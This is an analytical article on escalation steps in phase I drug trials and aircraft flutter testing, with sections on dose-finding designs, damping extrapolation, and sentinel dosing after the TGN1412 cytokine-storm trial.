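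Paoletti and colleagues describe how a typical trial would now proceed. The first five patients tolerate levels 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the sixth has a dose-limiting toxicity at level 4. On the updated curve, level 3 has a 14% risk, the closest to the 20% target, so the seventh patient gets level 3. That patient tolerates it, and the next update returns the recommended dose to level 4. Later versions of the method can also use partial results from patients still under observation.

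The evidence on overdosing is mixed. Paoletti and colleagues cite a review of first trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules in a tumour. Trials using continual reassessment treated an average of four patients above the maximum tolerated dose, compared with nine in trials using 3+3 or accelerated titration. Their median top dose was 30 times the starting dose, compared with 9 times in 3+3 trials. But investigators may have chosen continual reassessment for drugs that they expected to need large increases from the starting dose.

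Simulations allow a fairer comparison because they test every method on the same imaginary drug. They showed a slightly higher risk of overdosing with continual reassessment. Continual reassessment had a clearer advantage in accuracy, since the 3+3 rule had a 20% lower chance of finding the right dose, except when that dose was one of the lowest two levels. Still, every method usually found the right dose less than 60% of the time, which Paoletti and colleagues attribute mainly to small trials and the crude yes-or-no measure of toxicity.

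### Steps based on drug concentration

In 1986, Collins and colleagues proposed using drug exposure measured in patients to set dose steps instead. For many cancer drugs, toxicity follows exposure more closely than dose, so their target was the exposure that killed 10% of mice. Investigators would start at the usual tenth of the corresponding mouse dose, measure exposure in the first three patients, and set the next step according to how far that exposure was from the target.

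Two proposed rules use measured drug exposure to set dose steps. Under the square-root rule, the first increase multiplies the dose by the square root of the ratio of target to measured exposure, and later increases follow the modified Fibonacci percentages. Under the doubling rule, investigators double the dose until exposure reaches 40% of the target, then switch to the same percentages.

For doxorubicin, the usual starting dose would produce only about 2% of the target exposure, so exposure would have to rise fiftyfold. If exposure rises in proportion to dose, a first increase by a factor of 7.1, the square root of 50, would bring it to 14% of the target. Further increases of 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% twice would bring it to 88%, after six increases in all. The ordinary percentages need eleven increases to get close to the target.

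Under the doubling rule, exposure would rise from 2% of the target to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. Because 64% is above the 40% threshold, the switch to smaller steps then applies, and a 67% step would take exposure to 107%. A doubling from below the threshold reaches less than 80% of the target, so no doubling can overshoot if exposure stays proportional to dose and the target is right.

Looking back at earlier trials, Collins and colleagues estimated that their approach would have reduced the number of patients by 20–50%. A European cancer research group reviewed it favourably and found no case in which it would have added to the risk. But it was harder to use in new trials. In people, but not in mice, one relative of doxorubicin turned into a second toxic compound that reached ten times the concentration of the drug itself. Investigators rescued that trial by adding together the exposures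 to the two compounds. With another drug, CI-941, exposure varied widely between patients on the same dose and predicted toxicity no better than the dose did.

For some classes of drug, toxicity depends on how long exposure lasts, so total exposure is the wrong target. Investigators also disliked having to measure blood concentrations quickly enough to guide the next cohort. Rubinstein and Simon quote Collins's own later judgment that the method had "generally faded from regular use". The EMA retains part of the idea by advising investigators to plan dose increments around expected exposure in trials with healthy volunteers.

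### Which designs trials use now

Most phase I cancer trials still use the 3+3 rule. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. About 74% used 3+3, down from 88% in an earlier review. About 10% used model-based designs, compared with 1.6% of trials from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4% from 2008 to 2014 in earlier reviews. Li and colleagues attribute the slow change to shortages of time, money and statisticians, and to a lack of published examples to copy.

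Model-assisted designs avoid some of these obstacles because statisticians do the modelling beforehand and give the doctors a table of decisions. In the most popular version, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), investigators compare the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two fixed limits. For a target of 30%, the usual limits are about 24% and 36%. Two toxicities in six patients, or 33%, falls between these limits, so the trial would stay at the same dose, whereas under the 3+3 rule it would return to a lower dose.

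More recent protocols look quite different from the published trials. Subbiah reports in *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* that, among 367 cancer trials from 2021 to 2024, the share using Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. This figure probably differs from Li's mostly because trials published in 2020–22 had chosen their designs years before. Subbiah's sample also consists of industry protocols, but Li and colleagues found no significant difference in design between industry and academic trials.

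Subbiah's title refers to *Project Optimus*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began in 2021 to find the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm instead of the highest one that patients can tolerate. Using the highest tolerable dose suited chemotherapy, where more drug generally meant more effect. Targeted drugs may work just as well at lower doses, and patients often take them for much longer. According to Paoletti and colleagues, 62% of patients taking the lung cancer drug ceritinib at its maximum tolerated dose needed a dose reduction after the third cycle.

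FDA issued final, non-binding guidance in August 2024. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, describes its main recommendations as collecting data on drug exposure early, following tolerability over longer periods, and comparing several doses in a randomised trial. Subbiah reports that 30% of the 367 trials had a plan for optimising the dose. Deepak Bhamidipati, who led that study, told Targeted Oncology (2025) that under 20% of trials had such a plan in 2021 and the "vast majority" did in 2024. These statements can both be true only if relatively few of the 367 trials date from 2024.

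Methods for finding the maximum tolerated dose use only toxicity, so even a perfect one would not meet FDA's new aim. In *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 491 new designs and found that 59% base the dose on toxicity alone. Only 23 of the designs use measurements of drug concentration, which Collins wanted to rely on forty years ago.

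Trials under Project Optimus still have to use escalation to establish which doses are safe enough to compare, but comparing them takes more patients than a 3+3 cohort provides. Rubinstein and Simon calculated that a trial needs 20 patients at each of two doses to reliably distinguish a 50% response rate from a 90% one. Most real differences between neighbouring doses will be smaller than that, so detecting them will take larger groups.

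## Speed increments and pauses in flight testing

Flight testers choose each new speed based on what they measured at the last one, much as investigators do in an adaptive dose trial. They learn more from each step than the investigators do, because a test point gives the frequency and damping of every vibration the instruments can detect, while a cohort of three patients gives only three yes-or-no results. But damping can look adequate until the aircraft is close to its limit.

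In the early years of aviation, crews flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it stayed stable. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when Von Schlippe in Germany shook an aircraft at progressively higher speeds and plotted how strongly it responded. A sharp rise meant flutter was near. The method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the test equipment shook the structure too weakly and recorded its response badly. Test teams still shake the structure, measure the response and analyse it before going faster.

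### From the vibration test to the next speed

Most of the work comes before the first flight. Dave Staples, a flutter specialist at Textron Aviation, described in a talk how his team cleared the Cessna SkyCourier, an aircraft with two propeller engines. The team first built a computer model that treats the wings, fuselage and control surfaces as beams with known mass and stiffness. The model gives the frequency and damping of each mode, a pattern in which the structure naturally vibrates, such as a wing bending or twisting. The frequencies shift as airspeed rises, and two modes can begin to reinforce each other. The predicted flutter speed is the lowest speed at which the damping of any mode reaches zero.

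US rules for this class of aircraft require the analysis to extend 20% beyond the dive speed, the highest speed the flight test must reach. The SkyCourier's certification took about 1,700 runs of the model, many of them for failures such as a disconnected control surface.

Next, in the ground vibration test, engineers shake the parked aircraft with electromagnetic shakers and record its motion, in this case with 330 accelerometers. The frequency of a mode is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass. The team knows the mass to within about 1%, so they can calculate the stiffness from the measured frequency. In one comparison, the model predicted 9.9 Hz but the aircraft vibrated at 9.4 Hz, which implies that the model was about 11% too stiff. Staples considers that a good match; his team aims for frequencies within 5% in the main modes. Engineers use the results to correct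 the model, which supports the case for flying at dive speed, but the ground test itself cannot show that the aircraft is safe at that speed.

Flight tests start at low speed. The SkyCourier's flutter engineers monitored its vibrations from the first flights to learn what was normal while the risk was low. At each flutter test point, the pilot holds the speed and raps the controls, or small vanes on the wings and tail push the structure at chosen frequencies. Engineers measure the frequency and damping of the response, plot them against speed, and extend the trend to the next planned speed before they let the pilot fly at it. Regulators want to see no large or rapid loss of damping as the aircraft approaches its dive speed.

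The absence of flutter at a given speed is weak evidence of stability if nothing shook the structure hard enough. Kehoe describes a 1950s tail fin test in which the pilot's rudder pulses caused no flutter at one speed, but small rockets attached to the aircraft then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, testers of a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, saw no flutter when they relied on control pulses and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

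### Why early readings mislead

Suppose damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 350 and 3% at 400. These are percentages of critical damping, the minimum needed to prevent the structure from oscillating. A straight line through the first two readings reaches zero at 600 knots, a line through the last two at 475, and a quadratic curve through all three at 450.

A team that increased speed in 50-knot steps and relied on the latest straight-line extrapolation would go to 450 knots expecting a 25-knot margin before flutter. If the quadratic curve were right, the aircraft would flutter when it reached 450 knots.

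Making each step a fraction of the predicted margin does not solve this, because the steps are only cautious if the prediction is right. A rule might allow the aircraft to go only halfway to its predicted flutter speed. At 350 knots, with flutter predicted at 600, it would permit 475 knots. The later straight line puts flutter at exactly that speed, and the quadratic estimate puts it at 450.

A measurement error of half a percentage point also shifts the predicted limit by dozens of knots. If the reading at 400 knots were 3.5% instead of 3%, the line through the last two points would reach zero at 517 knots, and if it were 2.5%, at 450 knots.

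Extrapolation has worked where damping fell gradually. Kehoe gives the example of a KC-135, a large military jet, fitted with upturned wingtips. Two of its vibration modes, at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz, began to interact as speed rose, and damping fell steadily until the team stopped. An F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks allowed a stricter check of extrapolation, because its vibration stayed limited and the pilot could safely fly to the point of zero damping. A straight line through the earlier readings had predicted that point closely. But Kehoe doubts that current methods can predict a sudden loss of damping in time, and notes that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

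### Lind's comparison of prediction methods

NASA's Aerostructures Test Wing, a small wing that broke up under an F-15 in 2001, let engineers compare predictions with a real flutter speed. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) used the wing's flight data to test five prediction methods.

Four of the flutter prediction methods use only flight data. Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the damping readings. The envelope function uses the shape of a decaying vibration, which lasts longer as damping falls. The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin combines the frequencies and damping of two modes into one number that reaches zero at flutter. ARMA fits a statistical model to the structure's response to turbulence.

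The fifth method, the flutterometer, combines flight data with a theoretical model of the wing. At each test point it compares the measured response with the model's and widens the model's margins of error until they cover the data. It then calculates the lowest flutter speed consistent with those margins. Lind reports that at one early test point the margins included 4% for stiffness, 2% for aerodynamic forces and 73% for structural damping. The small errors in stiffness and aerodynamic forces affected the predicted speed most.

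Lind first had each method predict the flutter speed at a fixed Mach number, using only the data from that Mach number. The results, in feet per second, were as follows:

| Mach | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | none | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | none | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
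| 0.70 | 780 | none | none | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | none | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

"None" means that the fitted curve gave an impossible answer, such as a negative speed. At Mach 0.65, three of the data-based methods failed this way and the fourth was wrong by a factor of nearly four. One reason was that the bending mode, which eventually fluttered, barely showed up in many of the low-speed recordings. Only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping value.

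The table makes the flutterometer look better at low speeds than it should. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.80, so the other reference speeds come partly from a model of the wing, and the flutterometer uses such a model too. The close agreement at Mach 0.80 is also less impressive than it looks, because at a fixed Mach number a small difference in speed corresponds to a large difference in altitude. In a standard atmosphere, the flutterometer's 852 feet per second corresponds to flutter at about 13,000 feet, and the reference speed of 871 feet per second to flutter at about 7,000 feet.

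Lind also used all the data collected up to each test point to predict flutter at 10,000 feet. Speeds here are equivalent airspeeds, the sea-level speeds that would put the same air pressure on the structure. The wing fluttered at about 460 knots. Below 350 knots, the data-based predictions were scattered and sometimes impossible. Above 350, they converged on the true speed, with damping extrapolation and the flutter margin doing best. After the first test point, the flutterometer's prediction stayed at about 405 knots, 12% below the true speed.

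The difference arose because the damping readings showed no trend towards instability until the wing reached 350 to 375 knots, so no curve fitted to earlier readings could have found the limit. The flutterometer did not rely on a trend, but in this version its error margins could only grow, so better data at high speed could not make its predictions less cautious.

Lind therefore recommends using the flutterometer to guide the test at low speeds and relying more on the data-based methods as the aircraft approaches the flutterometer's predicted limit. This approach would have worked on this wing because damping began to fall before the aircraft reached 405 knots. If damping had stayed flat until 430 knots, the team would have reached the flutterometer's cautious limit without a useful trend for the data-based methods.

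It is unclear whether the flutterometer would be cautious on other aircraft. The wing's theoretical model already predicted flutter at too low a speed, 445 knots for Mach 0.60, and subtracting a margin for error from a low estimate makes it even lower. Lind acknowledges this and wanted to repeat the exercise with an accurate model. A model that predicted flutter at too high a speed would be an even harder test.

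### How large the steps have been

The planned Mach numbers for NASA's test wing rose in steps of 0.05 up to 0.80, with test points at up to three altitudes for each Mach number. At 10,000 feet, a step of 0.05 is about 27 knots of equivalent airspeed. The next step, to 0.825, was half as large, and the wing broke on the way to the test point after that.

Boom Supersonic flew a smaller aircraft, XB-1, to prepare for the supersonic airliner it is developing. Boom Supersonic (2024) lists flutter tests at Mach 0.60 on the fourth and fifth flights, 0.65 on the sixth, and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on the seventh. The eighth flight went no faster than Mach 0.82 while the crew tested the aircraft with its stability system switched off. XB-1 then reached Mach 0.87 on 13 December 2024 and 0.95 six days later, according to the company's flight log.

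NASA's X-59 took larger steps on its way from Mach 0.95 in April 2026 to Mach 1.4 in June.

| Aircraft | Mach numbers in order | First increase | Last increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA test wing, test points | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.825 | 10% | 3% |
| XB-1, flutter test points | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 8% | 7% |
| XB-1, later top speeds | 0.82, 0.87, 0.95 | 6% | 9% |
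| X-59, top speeds | 0.95, 1.1, 1.4 | 16% | 27% |

Only the team that intended to reach flutter made its steps much smaller near the end. The other two aircraft were predicted to flutter only outside their intended flight range, and their crews were checking that prediction. The last two rows use the top speed of each flight and omit smaller increases within flights, so the steps look larger than they were.

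Mach number also exaggerates the X-59's steps because flutter depends heavily on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the moving air on the structure. Dynamic pressure rises with the square of speed but falls as the air gets thinner, and the X-59 climbed as it accelerated. NASA (2026) reports that it reached 43,000 feet on the April flights, and it was at 55,000 feet when it reached Mach 1.4. If it flew Mach 0.95 at the lower altitude, its Mach number rose by 47% between the two flights, but dynamic pressure rose by only about 22%. Boom treated the two quantities separately with XB-1, which reached Mach 0.95 on its tenth flight, its highest dynamic pressure on its eleventh, and supersonic speed only after that.

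Mach number matters as well as dynamic pressure. Kehoe describes speeds around Mach 1 as the most critical for flutter, and both aircraft had to pass through them. Confidence in the larger steps depended on the models. After the X-59's 25th flight, NASA reported that the aircraft's stability margins and structural loads closely matched the simulations and that it had shown no unexpected instability or excessive vibration.

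Step size also has a practical minimum, because a pilot cannot hold speed perfectly. Diving through a boundary between warm and cold air can suddenly change the Mach number and take the aircraft past its intended test point, so Staples's crews measure air temperature on the way up. An increment smaller than that change would give little protection.

### Time at a test point

A vibration has to last long enough for engineers to measure how quickly it dies away. The time it takes to shrink by a factor of e (to about 37% of its size) is

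t = 1/(2π·f·ζ)

where f is the frequency and ζ is the damping as a fraction of critical damping. For a 5 Hz vibration:

| Damping | Time to shrink to 37% | Time to shrink to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 3% | 1.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 1% | 3.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| 0.5% | 6.4 seconds | 19 seconds |

The time a vibration needs to die away grows without limit as damping approaches zero, so a stay that is long enough at low speed can be too short near flutter. Engineers who shake the structure through a range of frequencies have the same problem, because a lightly damped vibration takes as long to build up as to die away. At 0.5% damping, a 5 Hz mode responds strongly over a band only about 0.05 Hz wide. A sweep at 0.5 Hz per second crosses that band in 0.1 seconds, long before the vibration reaches full size. The measured peak is then too low and too broad,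 which makes damping seem higher than it is.

NASA's test wing had 30 seconds of steady flight and a 60-second sweep at each test point. Other programmes have used from 15 seconds per sweep on the F-14 fighter to about 7 minutes on the YB-52 bomber. The F-14 needed 489 sweeps to clear its basic flight envelope, or about two hours of shaking in total. Most of the time in a flutter programme is spent reaching the test points and analysing the results.

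Test crews often have the least time at the speeds where they need the most. Many aircraft can reach their dive speed only by descending, and Staples says that Textron's jets can descend at nearly 30,000 feet a minute. At that rate, a 60-second sweep would use nearly 30,000 feet of altitude, and even a 15-second sweep would use about 7,500. Testers of the C-5A transport cut the sweep from 60 seconds to 30 during dives. Near the SkyCourier's dive speed, the crew sometimes needed a separate descent for each type of excitation.

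Repeating a short measurement reduces the effect of random noise, much as adding patients to a cohort does. But repetition can't fully replace a longer measurement if every recording ends before the vibration has had time to develop.

### Analysis in flight and after landing

In the 1940s, instruments recorded vibrations on photographic paper that needed developing before anyone could read it. Engineers usually worked out the damping by hand between flights, though some did so aboard the aircraft. Once radio telemetry became common in the 1950s, a team on the ground could examine one test point and clear the pilot for the next during the same flight. Computers sped up the calculations from the 1970s, but Kehoe notes that clearing a whole envelope took longer than before, because more complicated aircraft needed more test points and engineers analysed more data at each one.

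In the SkyCourier tests, three engineers watched the signals while a test director spoke to the crew. The pilots, the ground team or the crew of an accompanying aircraft could call off a test point. The pilots' judgment was final, and no engineer would ask them to repeat a point just because the analysis looked fine.

Telemetry lets a test continue quickly, but the quick analysis may be less reliable. Kehoe cites the engineer J. R. Wright's advice to estimate frequency and damping between flights, before clearing an aircraft for the next flutter test point. That gives people time to check doubtful readings without a pilot waiting and fuel running down.

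Neither approach covers the acceleration between test points, which Kehoe considers the most dangerous part of the test. Engineers do not calculate damping while the aircraft accelerates and have to rely on experience as they watch the raw signals. NASA's test wing broke up during such an acceleration, despite 90 seconds of measurement at the previous test point. Kehoe proposed calculating stability continuously, which would also remove the need to stop at each test point. The X-59 team has moved toward this with a computer simulation that runs during the flight and compares its predictions with the incoming data.

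Pauses between test flights give engineers time to study results and fix problems, while the observation window in a drug trial allows time for delayed effects to appear. After a five-month gap following its first flight, XB-1 flew at intervals of 6 to 27 days, with the shortest just before the jump to Mach 0.95. Boom repaired the device used to shake the structure before the fifth flight and investigated a weak GPS signal after the sixth. The X-59 team also uses the time between flights to review data, make repairs and adjust software. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports that the aircraft had made more than 40 flights by 30 October 2026. More than 15 of those flights took place in the ten weeks after its 25th.

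This pace makes sense for flutter, which appears within seconds if the structure is excited properly. Waiting another month would not make a hidden flutter problem easier to detect.

### Damage found after landing

Some harm gives no warning in the main damping readings. Panel flutter is a rippling of the aircraft's skin that stays at a steady size instead of growing, so a crew can keep flying while it weakens the metal. Kehoe reports that a fighter was lost in the 1950s when a hydraulic line attached to a fluttering panel failed. (Fatigue from years of normal service takes far longer to appear than a flight test lasts.)

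Heat can damage an aircraft in a single flight without anyone noticing until it lands. On 3 October 1967, William Knight flew the X-15A-2, a rocket-powered research aircraft, to Mach 6.7, up from Mach 4.94 on its previous flight. Shock waves around a dummy engine mounted under the tail concentrated the heat, which burned holes in the structure there. Engineers discovered the full extent of the damage when they inspected the aircraft after landing, and it never flew again.

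Heating from the air rises very roughly with the cube of speed, so that 36% increase in Mach number would produce about 2.5 times as much heating at the same altitude. For damage like this, the observation period has to include the inspection.

### The X-2 accident

The Bell X-2 was a rocket aircraft that the US Air Force used to explore flight at up to about three times the speed of sound. Frank Everest flew it at increasing speeds over a series of powered flights, reaching Mach 2.87 in July 1956. On 27 September, with the Air Force due to hand the aircraft over to NASA's predecessor, Milburn Apt flew it to about Mach 3.2 on his first flight in a rocket aircraft.

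Apt had instructions to avoid rapid control movements above Mach 2.7, where the X-2 was less stable. He began to turn back towards the base while still flying at around Mach 3. The aircraft rolled, yawed and pitched out of control through inertia coupling, in which rotation about one axis drives rotation about the others. Apt separated the nose section, which served as an escape capsule, but did not get out before it hit the ground.

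Apt's Mach number was about 11% higher than on Everest's fastest flight, a smaller increase than some of the steps that the X-59 later took safely. But the gradual build-up had only added to the aircraft's records. It had not prepared Apt, who went from no experience of rocket flight to a record speed in one step. His flight also combined that speed with a turn.

XB-1's crew approached a similar manoeuvre in stages. The aircraft would have to turn at 2g, twice the normal force of gravity, to line up for its supersonic run. Tristan Brandenburg, the pilot chosen for that run, took it to 2.78g on the fourth flight, which reached only Mach 0.617.

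## Sentinel dosing and spacing between participants

A clinic can give a new drug to a whole cohort in a single morning, whereas a test aircraft flies one test point at a time. European rules on the interval between participants date from a London trial on 13 March 2006.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system. In the first cohort of eight healthy men, six received the drug and two received placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the men received their infusions 10 minutes apart, each lasting 3 to 6 minutes.

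The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) cites the official inquiry's timings, which put the first infusion of the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, with a median delay of 60 minutes. The first headache therefore came no earlier than about 8:50, when five men had received the drug or were receiving it. If the first man's headache began after the median delay, it coincided with the last man's infusion.

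The men had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins that cause inflammation throughout the body. Their blood pressure fell about four hours after infusion, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

The protocol required a much longer wait between dose levels than between participants. The clinic had to observe the first cohort for 14 days before giving the next cohort five times the dose. That wait was about 2,000 times as long as the gap between two men in the first cohort. The volunteers' information sheet gave "practical reasons" for staggering their doses. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the UK regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the spacing, although the committee had a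 letter on TeGenero's notepaper acknowledging a low risk of a cytokine reaction.

The table below shows how many people would have received the drug if the intervals between participants had been longer. The calculation is for a trial in which six people are due to take the drug in turn, staff stop dosing as soon as the first person shows the given sign, and a dose due at that moment goes ahead.

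| Interval | Headache after 50 minutes | Headache after 90 minutes | Fall in blood pressure after 280 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A one-hour interval would have protected most of the men, but only if staff had treated a headache as a reason to stop. If they had waited for a fall in blood pressure before stopping, five of the six would still have received the drug. Blood tests would not have given an earlier warning, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples eight hours after infusion.

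### The European rules

BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that an early inquiry attributed the adverse events to the drug, not the trial's design. But the expert group that the UK government then appointed, chaired by Gordon Duff, recommended changes to trial design. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the group wanted only one person to receive the first dose of a novel, potentially higher-risk drug, with enough time for any reaction to develop before doctors dosed anyone else.

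EMA issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. Under its rule, as summarised in *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), one volunteer in each cohort takes the drug first, and an "adequate period of observation" follows before the others take it. EMA did not define "adequate" and left sponsors to justify the interval from the drug's properties and all the available data. In practice, the interval is usually at least a day.

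The European Medicines Agency (2007) published a 283-page document of comments on the draft guideline from drug companies and professional bodies. One company, Centocor, suggested turning the guideline into a list of "points to consider". The statisticians Bird, Bailey and colleagues say in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the consultation weakened the provisions on intervals.

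Slowing the infusion also limits harm, because staff can stop it before the participant has received the full dose. Hudson, in slides that EMA published, preferred an infusion over several hours to a slow injection. A four-hour infusion of TGN1412 would have delivered 21% of the dose after 50 minutes and 38% after 90 minutes, though the slower rate might also have delayed the symptoms.

The EMA's 2017 revision introduced the term "sentinel dosing" and covers it in section 8.2.6. After the observation period, investigators have to review all available data on the sentinels before they dose the rest of the cohort.

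Besides its default of a sentinel in every cohort, EMA lists circumstances later in a trial when the precaution may need to continue or begin:

- the dose has reached the steep part of the dose-response curve
- the drug is close to saturating its target, or exposure is close to the protocol's maximum
- exposure is not rising in proportion to dose
- participants have had symptoms that fall short of the stopping rules

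The list would be unnecessary if every cohort had a sentinel. It makes most sense for trials where the sponsor has justified omitting sentinels at first, or where dosing people one at a time should continue beyond the first pair.

Sentinel dosing also needs a stopping rule. At a minimum, the EMA wants trials in healthy volunteers to stop after one serious reaction, such as one that threatens life or puts someone in hospital, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two members of a cohort. A severe migraine in the sentinel would not trigger either rule, so sponsors who want to stop at that point need a stricter rule for the sentinel.

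### Choosing the interval

The Royal Statistical Society uses the term "proper interval" for a gap long enough for problems to emerge before the next person's dose. It should last at least until the drug's concentration in the blood, or its effect on the body, is expected to peak. Its working party suggests that it may be safer at the start of a trial to wait until the concentration has fallen back to a low level and no reaction has occurred.

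For many pills, the drug's concentration falls to a tenth of its peak in about a day. If a drug peaks after 2 hours and then has a half-life of 6 hours, it reaches that level about 20 hours after the peak, or 22 hours after the dose. But an antibody with a half-life of two weeks would take more than six weeks to fall that far. Sponsors of long-lasting drugs therefore have to base the wait between participants more on when they expect effects and side effects to appear.

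Peak concentration alone would have been a bad guide to the dosing interval for TGN1412. The concentration of an infused drug peaks at about the end of the infusion, here after 3 to 6 minutes, so even a 10-minute interval was long enough by that measure. The effects took much longer. In monkeys given TGN1412, two of the signalling proteins peaked after about 2 hours and another at 24 hours. TeGenero had also identified a cytokine reaction as a possible risk, so the interval should have allowed time for one to appear.

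Waiting for laboratory results can make the interval longer still. The working party wanted protocols to state both when staff would take samples and when investigators would receive the results. If a reaction shows up in the blood after 4 hours and the laboratory needs 8 more, then with a 6-hour interval the next person could take the drug before anyone has seen the result.

Sentinels are harder to use effectively when participants take repeated doses. Suppose participants take a drug daily and its half-life is one day. The first dose produces half of the eventual peak concentration, and the fourth brings it to 94%. A sentinel who starts one day early stays only one dose ahead of the others. If the sentinel falls ill on the fifth day, as the first affected volunteer did in the French trial of BIA 10-2474 in 2016, the others have already taken four doses. The sentinel would need to start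 at least five days early to protect them completely.

The number of intervals matters as well as their length. If six people must take the drug at each dose level, the Royal Statistical Society proposes two alternatives to dosing them together. In one, six people on the drug and six on placebo take their doses one at a time in random order, which requires 11 intervals. In the other, they take their doses in six pairs, each with one person on the drug and one on placebo, which requires five. A single sentinel pair followed by everyone else requires one interval but provides much less protection.

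### What one sentinel can show

If a dose harms 30% of people, a single sentinel has a 70% chance of escaping harm. If investigators initially think a dose is equally likely to harm 30% of people or 1%, one unharmed sentinel lowers the probability of the 30% rate only from 50% to 41%. After six unharmed participants in total, the probability is 11%.

Bonate and colleagues make the same point about a 10% risk. Giving the drug to one person has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing it, and giving it to six has only about a 1 in 2 chance. They worry that an uneventful sentinel dose creates a false sense of security.

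The main benefit of a sentinel is that fewer people are hurt when a dose is very dangerous. The table shows the average number harmed in a group of six, assuming that every reaction appears before the next dose and that the first reaction stops the trial.

| True risk | All six together | One sentinel, then five together | One at a time | Share of harm the sentinel prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
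| 100% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 42% |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1.35 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 1% |

The last column follows from a calculation. If the true risk is p, the sentinel reacts with probability p, and the other five then avoid a dose that would have harmed 5p of them on average. Using a sentinel therefore prevents an average of 5p² of the 6p cases expected when all six take the drug together, a share of 5p/6.

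If only some reactions appear during the interval, the share of harm that the sentinel prevents shrinks in proportion. For a 30% risk where half the reactions appear in time, the sentinel prevents 12.5% of the harm instead of 25%.

Bird and colleagues likewise argue that if only some volunteers are vulnerable to a drug, the sentinel may well not be one of them. They therefore consider one sentinel pair, used only at the lowest dose, generally insufficient for such a drug. They suggest that some or all cohorts may need several pairs, at least 24 hours apart.

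Investigators can learn far more from a harmed sentinel than from an unharmed one. In the TGN1412 trial, all six people given the drug reacted and neither of the two given placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society applied a standard significance test to these results and got a p-value of 0.036. That is only modest evidence, yet nobody doubted that the drug was responsible, because such reactions almost never happen on placebo and all six began soon after infusion. For the same reasons, one person with a cytokine storm would probably have been enough to stop the trial. A mild headache in a sentinel is much harder to interpret, since people on placebo get headaches too.

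### Objections to routine sentinel dosing

Bonate and colleagues, writing for the public policy committee of the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, want sponsors and regulators to decide case by case whether a trial needs a sentinel. They think routine use adds delay and cost with little benefit for low-risk drugs, such as a prodrug that the body converts into an already approved drug. They also object that ethics boards in the United States request sentinels inconsistently, sometimes when FDA has not.

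Bonate and colleagues are wrong, however, that EMA gives sponsors no flexibility over whether to use a sentinel. The 2017 guideline explicitly allows exceptions in proportion to the risk. The Royal Statistical Society also accepted simultaneous dosing if a sponsor could show that the risk was low enough. Bonate and colleagues disagree with EMA about the default, because EMA wants sponsors to justify leaving a sentinel out, while they want a reason for including one.

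The change might affect fewer trials than their argument suggests. Their own list of 13 features that could call for a sentinel includes a new mechanism of action, a steep dose-response curve, irreversible binding to the target and, for injected drugs, toxicity that would be hard to treat. Many genuinely new drugs would have at least one of these features.

The strongest evidence against sentinel dosing is that serious harm is rare in trials with healthy participants. At a research unit owned by Pfizer, 34 of 11,028 healthy participants who received a study drug had a serious adverse event. The drug caused 11 of these events, or about 1 per 1,000 participants, and none was life-threatening. If every drug carried that 1-in-1,000 risk, sentinels would be almost useless.

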